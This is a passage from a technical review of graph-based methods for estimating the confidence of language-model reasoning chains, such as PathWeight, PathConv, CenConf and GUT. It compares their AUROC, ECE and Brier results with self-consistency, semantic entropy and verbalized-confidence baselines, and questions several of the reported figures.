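$$C(12)=\frac{1}{1+(2-\gamma)^2}$$

This is 0.50 for $\gamma=1$ and lower for any smaller value. The shared steps that raised the exact score to 0.80 now slightly lower the answer's score. The next table compares all the scores, using $\gamma=0.9$ for the walk.

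| Confidence in 12, or in the majority answer | Four-chain example | 6 to 4, no shared steps | 6 to 4, five shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| CenConf | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| PathWeight | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| PathConv, exact count | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| PathConv, random walk | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

The value is 0.23 because a walk among six copies of a step has only a one-in-six chance of moving forward, so most walks run out of rounds before reaching the answer. The exact count and the walk rank the two answers in opposite order.

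The paper gives no value for $\gamma$ and doesn't specify which graphs were sampled, so it is unclear what the published PathConv scores measure. I would guess that they don't come from the algorithm as printed. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, uses the same kind of discounted random walk. When Zhang and colleagues tried it as an alternative to Katz centrality, its AUROC was 65.3%, compared with 83.5% for PathConv on the same benchmark.

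The ablation on $L$ supports the same conclusion. With $L=5$, the loop as printed can't reach an answer more than three steps from the question unless an equivalence edge provides a shortcut. The average chain has five or six steps, yet the reported AUROC at that setting is 81.2%.

### Mistakes that samples share

The scores in the example would be the same if 12 were wrong. Suppose a fence has six posts 3 metres apart, and the question is how long it is from the first post to the last. Chain 3 counts five gaps and multiplies by 3. Chain 4 places the posts at 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 metres and reads off the last position. Both get 15, which is correct. Chains 1 and 2 both start from the false claim that six posts have four gaps between them, and both get 12. The vote is tied, but the arithmetic is the same as before, so PathWeight gives the wrong answer a confidence of 0.67 and exact PathConv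 gives it 0.80.

How much this matters depends on how often samples from one model make the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, that chance is

$$\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If five samples are wrong, three with the answer 12 and two with the answer 18, the share of ordered pairs of wrong samples with matching answers is (6 + 2)/20 = 0.4. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem from two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without a long reasoning phase, and averaged this share over the problems with at least two wrong samples.

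| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

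If wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine wrong options of MMLU-Pro, two of them would match 11% of the time, but they actually match five to seven times as often. The open-ended mathematics problems in MATH-500 have no fixed list of options to explain the overlap, yet two wrong samples still agree in 30% to 51% of cases. Turning reasoning on raised the rate of agreement between wrong answers in all ten comparisons. The rate was still higher in all nine comparisons when Althoubi used only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, which rules out the explanation that reasoning mode simply leaves harder problems unsolved.

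The extreme case is a mistake that appears in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and in its most probable response. On short science and trivia questions, these errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more frequent as models grew, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 82% to 92% when the wrong answers in the test varied between samples, and 36% to 54% when they were the same in every sample.

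All three graph scores divide an answer's score by the total over all answers, so when every chain reaches the same answer, the confidence is 1, whatever the steps look like. The graph scores can therefore only improve on self-consistency for questions on which the chains disagree. In the *Reasoning Consensus* experiments, 24% of votes among the 12 chains were unanimous, and 12.6% of those unanimous votes were wrong.

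Two further studies suggest that more samples from the same model add little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines Fermi estimation, which means rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of two draws from one model had a correlation $\rho$ of 0.906. Averaging $m$ equally correlated draws is worth

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

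independent ones, so 30 draws are worth 1.1. Numerical estimates are a different task from multi-step proofs or calculations, and the figure shouldn't be carried over directly. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) covers hard science questions, on which a vote among 64 samples can be less accurate than a single sample because the model's most likely answer is wrong. Althoubi cites its figures for two models, for which voting reduced accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of GPQA-Diamond problems. PathWeight would make such a wrong majority look more certain still if its chains also had steps in common.

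Chains that reach the same wrong answer don't necessarily share a wrong step, since they can make different errors. Parulekar and colleagues provide more direct evidence by measuring how many merged steps the chains for an answer have in common, for both the correct answer and the leading wrong one. On questions where their graph and the vote were both right or both wrong, the chains for the correct answer overlapped by only 0.8 percentage points more than those for the leading wrong one. They write that support corroborates an answer but does not verify it. In one medical question, six chains called a birth defect an omphalocele although the correct diagnosis was gastroschisis.

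They also found cases where correct reasoning is varied. In FOLIO, a set of logic puzzles, the task is to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises. Their graph got 13 questions wrong that the vote got right, and the correct answer to nine of them was "uncertain". They suggest that chains reach "uncertain" in many different ways, so fewer of their steps merge and the graph selects a definite answer instead.

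Zhang and colleagues sampled all ten chains from one model. Using chains from several models should help, because models make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a constant error.

### Results on three benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH-500, the science and engineering part of MMLU-Pro, and FOLIO. The paper refers to the Llama model as both Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. The table gives AUROC in percent. Some of the same researchers developed LUQ, an earlier method for long texts.

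| Model and benchmark | p(true) | Self-consistency | LUQ | CenConf | PathConv | PathWeight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MATH-500 | 60.9 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 80.9 | 81.5 |
| Gemma, MMLU-Pro STEM | 59.4 | 69.8 | 69.6 | 77.9 | 78.5 | 80.8 |
| Gemma, FOLIO | 62.3 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 78.3 | 81.2 | 82.9 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 64.0 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro STEM | 63.3 | 73.1 | 73.5 | 81.0 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
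| Llama, FOLIO | 64.8 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 84.0 | 85.5 |

The paper's text reports that PathWeight raises AUROC on MATH-500 from 60.9% to 81.5% for Gemma and from 64.0% to 84.0% for Llama, but the baseline is p(true), the weakest method in the table. Compared with self-consistency, PathWeight gains 6.2 points for Gemma and 4.7 for Llama on MATH-500, 11.0 and 8.9 on MMLU-Pro, and about 6 on FOLIO. These gains are still substantial, and they appear in all six comparisons. CenConf's lead varies more, from 0.5 points for Llama on FOLIO to 8.1 for Gemma on MMLU-Pro.

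The paper reports no margins of error. With 500 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC of 84% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points. The margin for the difference between two methods on the same questions is usually smaller.

It is less clear whether the gains come from the reasoning steps. Self-consistency produces many ties, so almost any sensible way to break them will raise AUROC. CenConf and PathWeight break them partly by how the remaining votes are distributed, which is information about answers, not steps. The experiments lack a useful control, a score that raises the vote counts to the fifth power without building a graph. If that score matched PathWeight, the steps would be adding nothing.

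They also lack a comparison with response length. Althoubi found that length alone predicted correctness on MATH-500 with an AUROC between 84% and 93% across eight newer models, because models write more on problems that are hard for them. Length was a much weaker predictor on multiple-choice questions, with an AUROC between 52% and 80%. PathWeight multiplies over steps, so it may partly reflect length.

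Parulekar and colleagues found a small advantage when choosing answers, but the gain in AUROC could still be larger. Choosing an answer only requires comparing answers to the same question, while AUROC also depends on how answers to different questions rank against each other. If chains share more steps on easy questions, PathWeight will give an answer that wins 8 to 2 a higher score on an easy question than on a hard one, which improves the ranking without changing which answer is chosen.

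The Brier scores, also in percent, are less uniform.

| Model and benchmark | Self-consistency | CenConf | PathConv | PathWeight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MATH-500 | 24.4 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| Gemma, MMLU-Pro STEM | 25.5 | 18.3 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Gemma, FOLIO | 24.1 | 16.6 | 21.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 15.1 | 16.1 | 10.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro STEM | 22.5 | 19.7 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
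| Llama, FOLIO | 20.5 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 19.4 |

For Llama on MATH-500, PathWeight's gain disappears and CenConf is slightly worse than the vote. The same happens to PathConv on FOLIO, where its 21.8 is barely better than the 23.2 a constant score would get, given that the model answered 63.5% of those questions correctly.

Some of these results are hard to reconcile. For Llama on MATH-500, PathConv has a worse AUROC and ECE than PathWeight (its ECE is 15.8% against 10.4%), yet its Brier score is a third lower, which is better. On FOLIO, it beats self-consistency on AUROC and ECE but has a worse Brier score. Such combinations are possible because the three measures summarise the scores differently, but gaps this large are surprising.

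PathWeight's 85.5% for Llama on FOLIO is surprising for another reason. Althoubi points out that lucky guesses limit the AUROC of any score on a multiple-choice test. If a model with accuracy $a$ either knows the answer or guesses evenly, and a guess succeeds with probability $c$, then it knows a share $k=(a-c)/(1-c)$ of the answers, and the highest possible AUROC is

$$\frac{k}{a}+\frac{(1-k)\,c}{2a}$$

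With an accuracy of 63.5% and three possible labels, the limit is 85.6%, so PathWeight would be almost perfect. In Althoubi's own sixteen tests of answer agreement, no model came closer than 9.4 points to its limit. The limit is only approximate because real models don't guess evenly, but the result is worth checking.

PathWeight lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in every comparison. On MATH-500, ECE fell from 21.6% to 15.5% for Gemma and from 18.2% to 10.4% for Llama, with similar drops elsewhere. The comparisons didn't include a version of self-consistency recalibrated on separate questions, so a simple rescaling might have achieved the same improvement.

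Both models date from 2024, and these results are now mainly of historical interest. Llama answered 49.8% of MATH-500 correctly, which left many errors to detect. The four open reasoning models in Althoubi's 2026 study, two of them about the same size, answered between 94.8% and 96.4% correctly with a single sample.

### Choice of settings

Using Llama on MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues found that PathWeight's AUROC rose from 79.1% with three chains to 81.7% with five, 84.0% with ten and 84.5% with twenty. PathWeight with three chains did about as well as self-consistency with ten, although the paper gives no self-consistency results for smaller samples.

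For CenConf, the choice of centrality measure matters more than the decision to use a graph. On MATH-500, Katz centrality reached 83.0%, compared with 79.3% for a plain vote. Closeness, which is based on the distance to other nodes, reached only 69.2%, and PageRank and Laplacian centrality reached about 65%. Zhang and colleagues chose Katz centrality after seeing these results, so its MATH-500 score is somewhat inflated, and MMLU-Pro and FOLIO are fairer tests.

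An attenuation $\alpha$ of 0.01 gave 79.5%, 0.1 gave 83.0%, 0.2 gave 82.2% and 0.5 gave 78.9%. At 0.01 the steps have almost no influence, and the result is close to self-consistency. The results at larger values are difficult to interpret because Katz centrality requires $\alpha$ to be smaller than one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. Otherwise, the contributions that matching steps pass back and forth grow without limit. A step that appears in $k$ chains produces an eigenvalue of at least $k-1$, so $\alpha=0.5$ breaks the condition when three chains share a step, and $\alpha=0.2$ breaks it when six do. The default of 0.1 can meet the condition when up to ten chains share a step.

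### Giving low-confidence questions a second attempt

In the last experiments, Zhang and colleagues used PathWeight to find the questions with the lowest confidence. They then either asked Llama to review and correct its answers or passed the questions to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | First answer | Review 5% | Review 15% | Review all | Larger model for 5% | Larger model for 15% | Larger model for all |
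|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 49.8 | 52.1 | 54.3 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 58.1 |
| MMLU-Pro STEM | 47.3 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 49.1 | 52.9 | 56.3 |
| FOLIO | 63.5 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 70.4 |

Reviewing only the least confident 15% of answers worked better than reviewing all of them, probably because a model asked to find flaws sometimes abandons a correct answer. Passing the 15% of questions selected by PathWeight to the larger model gave more than half the gain from passing all of them. A random 15% would be expected to give 15% of the full gain. On MATH-500, that would be 1.2 points, compared with 4.8 for PathWeight's selection.

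The selection is clearly better than chance, but the experiment doesn't compare it with any other way of choosing the questions, not even vote share, which can be computed from the same ten chains. An AUROC advantage of 5 points might barely change which questions fall in the bottom 15%.

Oddly, on the least confident 5% of questions, the small model's review of its own answers raised accuracy more than the larger model did on all three benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the review raised overall accuracy by 2.9 points, so it must have corrected wrong answers on at least 58% of those questions.

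PathWeight has already generated ten further chains by the time it produces a score, so a user could replace a doubtful first answer with the majority answer instead of making a second attempt. This would take no extra computation, but the paper doesn't report how accurate it would be. Better confidence scores also don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Althoubi weighted the votes of sampled answers with seven confidence-based methods, none of them graph-based. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly more accurate than a plain majority vote.

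## Route scoring tested against other methods on newer models

PathWeight's lead over answer-level methods disappeared when Wang and Zhang tested it in June 2026. They compared 24 black-box methods on four models from 2025, and PathWeight ranked answers about as well as semantic entropy, which does not use the reasoning steps. Methods that use the model's stated confidence in several candidate answers did much better. Wang and Zhang describe CenConf, PathConv and Topo-UQ in their survey but did not run them.

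Wang and Zhang tested the methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Three of their four datasets have open-ended questions. TriviaQA questions require a single fact, HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and CoQA questions are part of a conversation. The fourth dataset, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, and they used its multiple-choice version. They drew 500 questions from each dataset and set aside 50 for tuning. Methods that need repeated sampling got five responses per question. For the open-ended questions, GPT-5.1 compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong. For TruthfulQA, a program extracted the chosen option.

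The table gives averages in percent over the four models and, for open questions, over the three datasets. A dash means there is no result for that format.

| Method | Open: AUROC | Open: ECE | Open: Brier | Choice: AUROC | Choice: ECE | Choice: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathWeight | 76.0 | 18.8 | 18.4 | 62.9 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Semantic entropy | 76.1 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 69.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 |
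| Degree | 78.2 | 13.5 | 15.7 | – | – | – |
| Verbalized distribution, one response | 77.1 | 14.1 | 16.9 | 79.5 | 8.9 | 15.6 |
| Verbalized distribution, five responses | 82.5 | 8.6 | 12.7 | 84.4 | 6.0 | 12.9 |
| DiNCo | 81.7 | 12.7 | 14.5 | – | – | – |
| SteerConf | 82.6 | 16.2 | 15.3 | 76.5 | 9.9 | 15.6 |
| T3 | – | – | – | 85.8 | 13.4 | 16.8 |

The 0.1-point gap between PathWeight and semantic entropy on open questions is meaningless. A single AUROC from 500 questions has a margin of error of at least about 4 points, and each method was ahead in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The verbalized distribution's lead over PathWeight is more convincing. With five responses, it beat PathWeight in all twelve combinations, and even with one response it did slightly better on average than PathWeight did with five.

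CoTA, which counts matching steps without building a graph, did worse than PathWeight. CoTA's AUROC was 69.8% on open questions and 50.2% on multiple-choice questions, where it was no better than guessing.

The methods don't all score the same answers. Semantic entropy and degree both score one answer that the model gives with almost no randomness, while the verbalized methods and SteerConf select their own answers. Average accuracy on open questions was close to 70% in every case, so the difference probably matters little.

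### How the leading methods work

For a *verbalized probability distribution*, the model lists the answers it considers possible and gives them probabilities that must add up to 1. On open questions, it can also assign some probability to "None of the above". Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) proposed this in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* because a model that rates only its own answer tends to overlook the alternatives.

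They also removed each requirement in turn. With GPT-4.1 on open questions, AUROC fell from 71.8% to 68.8% without "None of the above". Without the rule that the probabilities add up to 1, AUROC on multiple choice fell from 76.0% to 68.0%. On open questions it rose slightly, to 73.3%, but ECE increased from 10.0% to 17.5%.

In the five-response version, Wang and Zhang grouped answers with the same meaning, averaged the confidence in each group and chose the answer with the highest average. They note that even a few inconsistent responses can noticeably lower the result, so the score seems to work like a vote weighted by stated confidence. The same averaging raised ordinary verbalized confidence, where the model rates only its own answer, from 72.2% to 80.8%. Much of the advantage over PathWeight therefore comes from combining repeated answers with stated confidence, and the full distribution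 adds a little more.

*SteerConf* asks the same question five times, with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, multiply the average stated confidence $\mu$ by the share $\kappa$ of the most common answer and by a factor that falls as the stated confidences spread out:

$$C_{\text{Steer}}=\mu\cdot\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

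Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the five confidences. If they are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.7 and the last factor is 0.80. If four of the five answers agree, the score is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.80, or about 0.45. Rival answers affect SteerConf's score only by reducing the vote share. A separate rule uses the score to select one of the five responses, so SteerConf may not return the most common answer.

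*DiNCo* corrects for a model's tendency to assign too much confidence to whatever claim it is asked about. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that has no information about an actor but might assign 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to 1990. DiNCo divides the confidence in the chosen answer by the total confidence in that answer and its alternatives if the total exceeds 1, which here gives 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. An NLI model reduces the weight of alternatives that duplicate one another or don't contradict the answer. The final score averages the resulting value with self-consistency.

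Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the idea on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with ten candidate answers to each. Qwen3-8B's stated confidences had a higher total, on average, when its own answer was wrong. They also found that the answer the model was most likely to generate was the one it rated highest on only 592 of the questions, which is a reason to include self-consistency. In the original method, the model rates each candidate separately. Wang and Zhang simplified this by asking for five candidates and their confidences in one list, so their result may not reflect the full method.

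*T3* is a method for multiple-choice questions. The model first writes a justification for every option, as if that option were correct. It then sees all the justifications together and gives each option a probability. In *Think Twice Before Trusting*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that good reasons for other options counteract a model's trust in its own first answer. They also shuffle the justifications and average the results, because the order affects the scores. The extra justifications can lower accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 66.0% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly with T3, compared with 78.0% for its ordinary answers.

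### Calibration

PathWeight was also poorly calibrated. Its average Brier score on HotpotQA was 29.1%, worse than the 25% that a confidence of 50% for every answer would have given. The five-response verbalized distribution got 15.6%. One likely cause of PathWeight's poor calibration is that it gives every unanimous answer a confidence of 1. Qwen3-4B answered only about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and PathWeight's ECE for that model on HotpotQA was 41.2%.

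The ECE comparison with semantic entropy is not quite fair, because semantic entropy has no natural scale from 0 to 1. Wang and Zhang had to map it onto one, and they had set aside questions partly for that purpose. They list both PathWeight and the verbalized distribution among the methods that need no mapping, but the verbalized distribution's ECE was less than half of PathWeight's.

The leading methods could also have a high AUROC but poor calibration. With SteerConf, GPT-5-mini answered 96.4% of the CoQA questions correctly but had an ECE of 44.0%. Wang and Zhang suspect that this model gives too much weight to the most cautious instruction, which makes it systematically underconfident.

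### Results on multi-step questions

If PathWeight needs several steps to be useful, it should have a larger advantage on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA. The table gives AUROC for each set of open questions, averaged over the four models.

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathWeight | 77.9 | 78.4 | 71.7 |
| Semantic entropy | 76.8 | 78.2 | 73.3 |
| Degree | 78.3 | 80.0 | 76.2 |
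| Verbalized distribution, five responses | 84.0 | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| DiNCo | 79.8 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| SteerConf | 83.1 | 85.8 | 78.9 |

PathWeight leads semantic entropy by 1.2 points on TriviaQA and by 0.3 on HotpotQA. It also does worse relative to degree on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA. These differences are small, but neither suggests that PathWeight benefits from questions with more steps.

HotpotQA is still a limited test of route scoring because its steps mostly consist of recalling facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. A chain can be well organised and still fail because the model can't correctly recall one of the facts. Agreement between two routes to the same poorly recalled fact may also be weaker evidence than agreement between two calculations of the same number.

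### Why the results differ from the original paper

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, PathWeight had the highest AUROC in five of six comparisons. The two studies differed in at least five ways, and the data can show the separate effects of only some of these differences.

Stronger competing methods account for part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues did not compare PathWeight with verbalized distributions, SteerConf or DiNCo. But both studies tested the degree method, which was 15 to 20 points behind PathWeight in the original tests and is 2 points ahead on open questions in the new benchmark.

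The original degree baseline was probably weak. Degree computed from final numbers nearly equals self-consistency, yet on MATH-500 Zhang and colleagues report degree scores more than 11 points below self-consistency for both models. They may have computed degree by comparing whole written solutions instead. Wang and Zhang used their NLI model to compare answers. Self-consistency is the better reference point, and PathWeight originally beat it by 5 to 11 points, but Wang and Zhang did not include plain self-consistency among their 24 methods.

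PathWeight trails the five-response verbalized distribution by 6.5 points on open questions, and the number of samples probably explains little of that gap. Both methods had the same number of samples, and PathWeight lost 2.3 points on MATH-500 when Zhang and colleagues cut the number of chains from ten to five. More samples might narrow the gap, since Wang and Zhang found that sampling-based methods generally improved with larger samples while verbalized methods fluctuated.

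Averaged over the open questions, route scoring and semantic entropy are within a point of each other on each of the four models, including Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than either of the original models. The choice of model therefore doesn't explain the tie. Newer models may have helped the competing methods, however. Ordinary verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 61% to 67% in the original tests and averaged 72% on the new open questions, although the questions and prompts also differ.

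The type of question matters. PathWeight scored 81% to 82% on the science and engineering questions of MMLU-Pro but only 63% on TruthfulQA, although both are multiple choice. TruthfulQA is a bad case for a score that rewards repeated steps, because a model that has learned a popular misconception is likely to repeat it in every chain. This can't be the whole explanation, since semantic entropy also does worse when chains share a mistake, yet it scored 6 points higher than PathWeight on TruthfulQA.

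*How the steps are obtained* is the hardest factor to assess. Zhang and colleagues had the model write small numbered steps, whereas Wang and Zhang let it reason in ordinary text and used a separate extractor to divide the text into steps. If the extracted steps rarely match across chains, almost none merge and PathWeight reduces to the vote share. That would explain why PathWeight ties with semantic entropy on open questions. Wang and Zhang attribute the tie to PathWeight's sensitivity to small differences in how chains express their reasoning.

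The result on TruthfulQA fits this explanation less well. If no steps had matched, PathWeight should have ranked answers about as well as other vote-based scores, but it did several points worse. Some steps must have matched, and the matches seem to have made the ranking worse. Neither study reports how many steps matched. Running PathWeight on the same questions with both kinds of steps would show whether the extractor caused the problem.

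### Evidence on mathematics and logic

Wang and Zhang's benchmark contains no mathematics or formal logic, so it does not overturn the original results on MATH-500 and FOLIO. No independent study from 2026 appears to test PathWeight, PathConv or CenConf on such problems. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares graphs with plain sampling, but it uses multi-step factual questions and starts from correct dependency graphs supplied with the dataset, not from routes merged across chains.

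The methods that performed best on factual questions might not do so on mathematics. Wang, Ma and Liu tested verbalized distributions on MMLU-Pro and two sets of medical questions, and the average AUROC from a single response was between 67% and 76%, depending on the model. PathWeight's AUROC of 81% to 82% on part of MMLU-Pro isn't directly comparable, because it came from ten chains, older models and a different selection of questions. SteerConf's own tests include the school math problems in GSM8K, with models such as GPT-3.5.

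Newer evidence gives some support to the assumption behind route scoring. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* used 1,000 reasoning graphs to measure the largest structure that graphs have in common, and found more overlap among correct chains than among wrong ones. Parulekar and colleagues found almost no such difference where their graph and the vote did equally well. Both findings could be true if the 1,000 graphs come from a mix of easy and hard questions and chains overlap more on the easy ones.

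## Adding token probabilities to the reasoning graph

Topo-UQ and the route scores treat every reasoning step alike, whether the model generated it with near certainty or picked it from many similarly likely alternatives. GUT, a method from September 2026, tries to use that difference. Liang and colleagues merge sampled chains into one graph, give each step an uncertainty based on the model's token probabilities, and reduce the graph to a single number. GUT needs those probabilities, so it isn't a black-box method and can't run on a model whose provider hides them.

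### Merging steps without creating loops

The model writes ten chains per question in small numbered steps. Edges connect the steps of each chain in order, and an NLI model merges two steps from different chains if each entails the other.

Merging every matching pair can create a loop. Suppose one solution to Henry's problem places the first stop at mile 20 and then the second at mile 45, while another gives the same two facts in the opposite order. After both merges, one edge runs from "mile 20" to "mile 45" and another runs back. A path could then follow this loop forever, so the graph would have no longest path.

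GUT prevents this by adding the chains one at a time and restricting which nodes each step can merge with. When a step of the new chain merges with an existing node, later steps in that chain can't merge with that node or any of its ancestors (the nodes from which a path leads to it). In the example, the second chain's first step, "mile 45", merges with the existing "mile 45" node. The existing "mile 20" node is an ancestor of that node, so the second chain's "mile 20" stays a separate node.

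The resulting graph has no loops, but a harmless change in the order of steps now looks like extra reasoning. The graph also depends on which chain GUT starts with. For example, if one chain contains the steps a, b, c and another c, a, b, the merged graph has five nodes when GUT starts with the first chain and four when it starts with the second.

### The uncertainty of a step

The paper lists four ways to measure uncertainty at a single token. Three are the entropy of the model's distribution over possible next tokens, the negative probability of the most likely token, and the negative probability of the token the model actually wrote. The experiments use the fourth, the average log probability over the vocabulary $\mathcal V$:

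$$U(t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\log\pi(v)$$

Here $\pi(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at that position. The value is highest when all tokens are equally likely. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give −0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give −2.31. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen3's, the value can't exceed −11.9. The paper reports averages as high as −6.2, so the calculation probably covers only the most likely tokens at each position.

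GUT averages token uncertainty over every window of six consecutive tokens in a step, then averages the highest 3% of those windows. This is because a plain average over a long step would hide a short passage of high uncertainty. A step of 105 tokens has 100 windows, so the three most uncertain ones determine its score. GUT can use the first or last few windows instead, since earlier research found the opening and closing tokens of a step especially informative. When steps merge into one node, the node's uncertainty is the average of theirs.

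All these values are negative, so summing them would make larger graphs look more certain. A follow-up paper, *GRUET* (Liang, Hu and Zhang, 2026), replaces each value $U$ with $-1/U$, which is positive and keeps the values in the same order. The GUT paper doesn't mention this step, but its published scores are positive, so it presumably does something similar.

### Three scores from one graph

Suppose a model writes three chains for Henry's problem. All three begin by placing the first stop at mile 20 (A). One then places the second stop at mile 45 (B) and answers 25. The other two note that 40 miles remain after the first stop (C). One of these subtracts the last 15 miles (D) and also answers 25. The other answers 40 without another step. The uncertainties in the table are invented. A node's level is the length of the longest path to it from the question.

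| Node | Follows | Level | Uncertainty | Propagated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | question | 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| B | A | 2 | 0.2 | 0.220 |
| C | A | 2 | 0.3 | 0.320 |
| D | C | 3 | 0.1 | 0.164 |
| Answer 40 | C | 3 | 0.2 | 0.264 |
| Answer 25 | B and D | 4 | 0.1 | 0.177 |

The *width* score adds up the uncertainties on the level with the most nodes. Levels 2 and 3 tie with two nodes each. GUT uses the earlier level, so the score is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, whereas level 3 would have given 0.3.

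The *height* score does the same along the longest path. That path runs through A, C, D and the answer 25, which gives 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6.

The *propagation* score treats the graph as a feedforward neural network, in which each node passes its value on to the nodes after it. A node's value $h$ is its own uncertainty plus a fraction $\omega$ of the values of the nodes that point to it. All answers then feed into one extra output node:

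$$h(v)=U(v)+\omega\sum_{p\to v}h(p),\qquad U_{\text{prop}}(x)=\omega\sum_a h(a)$$

GUT sets $\omega$ to 0.2. For example, the answer 25 gets 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.220 + 0.164) = 0.177, and the final score is 0.2 × (0.264 + 0.177) = 0.088. This calculation assumes that nodes pass their values on unchanged, as they do in GRUET.

The recursion is the Katz centrality from CenConf, but it uses each node's uncertainty instead of a fixed base value. Unlike CenConf, GUT keeps only the total over all answers. Each edge reduces a contribution to a fifth of its value, so nodes near the end contribute the most. In the example, the uncertainties of the two answers supply 68% of the score, the steps just before them 27%, and everything earlier less than 5%. The propagation score is therefore close to a count of the different answers, each weighted by its uncertainty.

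Like Topo-UQ's score, all three belong to the question, so the answers 25 and 40 both get 0.088.

### Results on four models and five datasets

Liang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They judged whether the model had answered correctly from a separate response, sampled with less randomness than the ten chains. The table gives the AUROC of the propagation score in percent, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

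| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | FOLIO | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.7 (89.6) | 75.9 (64.2) | 81.8 (49.6) | 79.1 (72.4) | 83.6 (69.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6 (84.1) | 80.1 (53.8) | 89.5 (38.0) | 73.5 (68.5) | 81.8 (60.8) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.5 (71.1) | 80.7 (42.2) | 82.9 (22.3) | 80.8 (43.8) | 78.5 (43.3) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.3 (28.9) | 76.5 (18.0) | 67.5 (9.1) | 62.2 (44.8) | 66.9 (29.2) |

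They compared GUT with 45 other methods and report that propagation beat the best of them by an average of 13.3 points in AUROC. Its lead was 9.7 points in the area under the precision-recall curve and 11.8 points in the *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR). PRR measures how much accuracy improves as a user discards the most uncertain answers, scaled so that random discarding gives 0 and perfect discarding gives 100.

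However, PRR and AUROC contradict each other for most of the competing methods. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, a version of the degree method has a PRR of 60.8, far better than chance, but an AUROC of 25.4%, far worse than chance. One of the two calculations probably used the score with the wrong sign. Reversing the sign would change the AUROC to 74.6%. The next table gives AUROC for Qwen3-4B. It shows the strongest competing method before and after reversing the sign wherever PRR is positive and AUROC is below 50%.

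| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | FOLIO | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUT, width | 81.7 | 76.6 | 82.4 | 64.2 | 75.5 |
| GUT, height | 71.4 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 70.1 | 72.8 |
| GUT, propagation | 86.6 | 80.1 | 89.5 | 73.5 | 81.8 |
| Topo-UQ | 64.8 | 53.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 | 58.7 |
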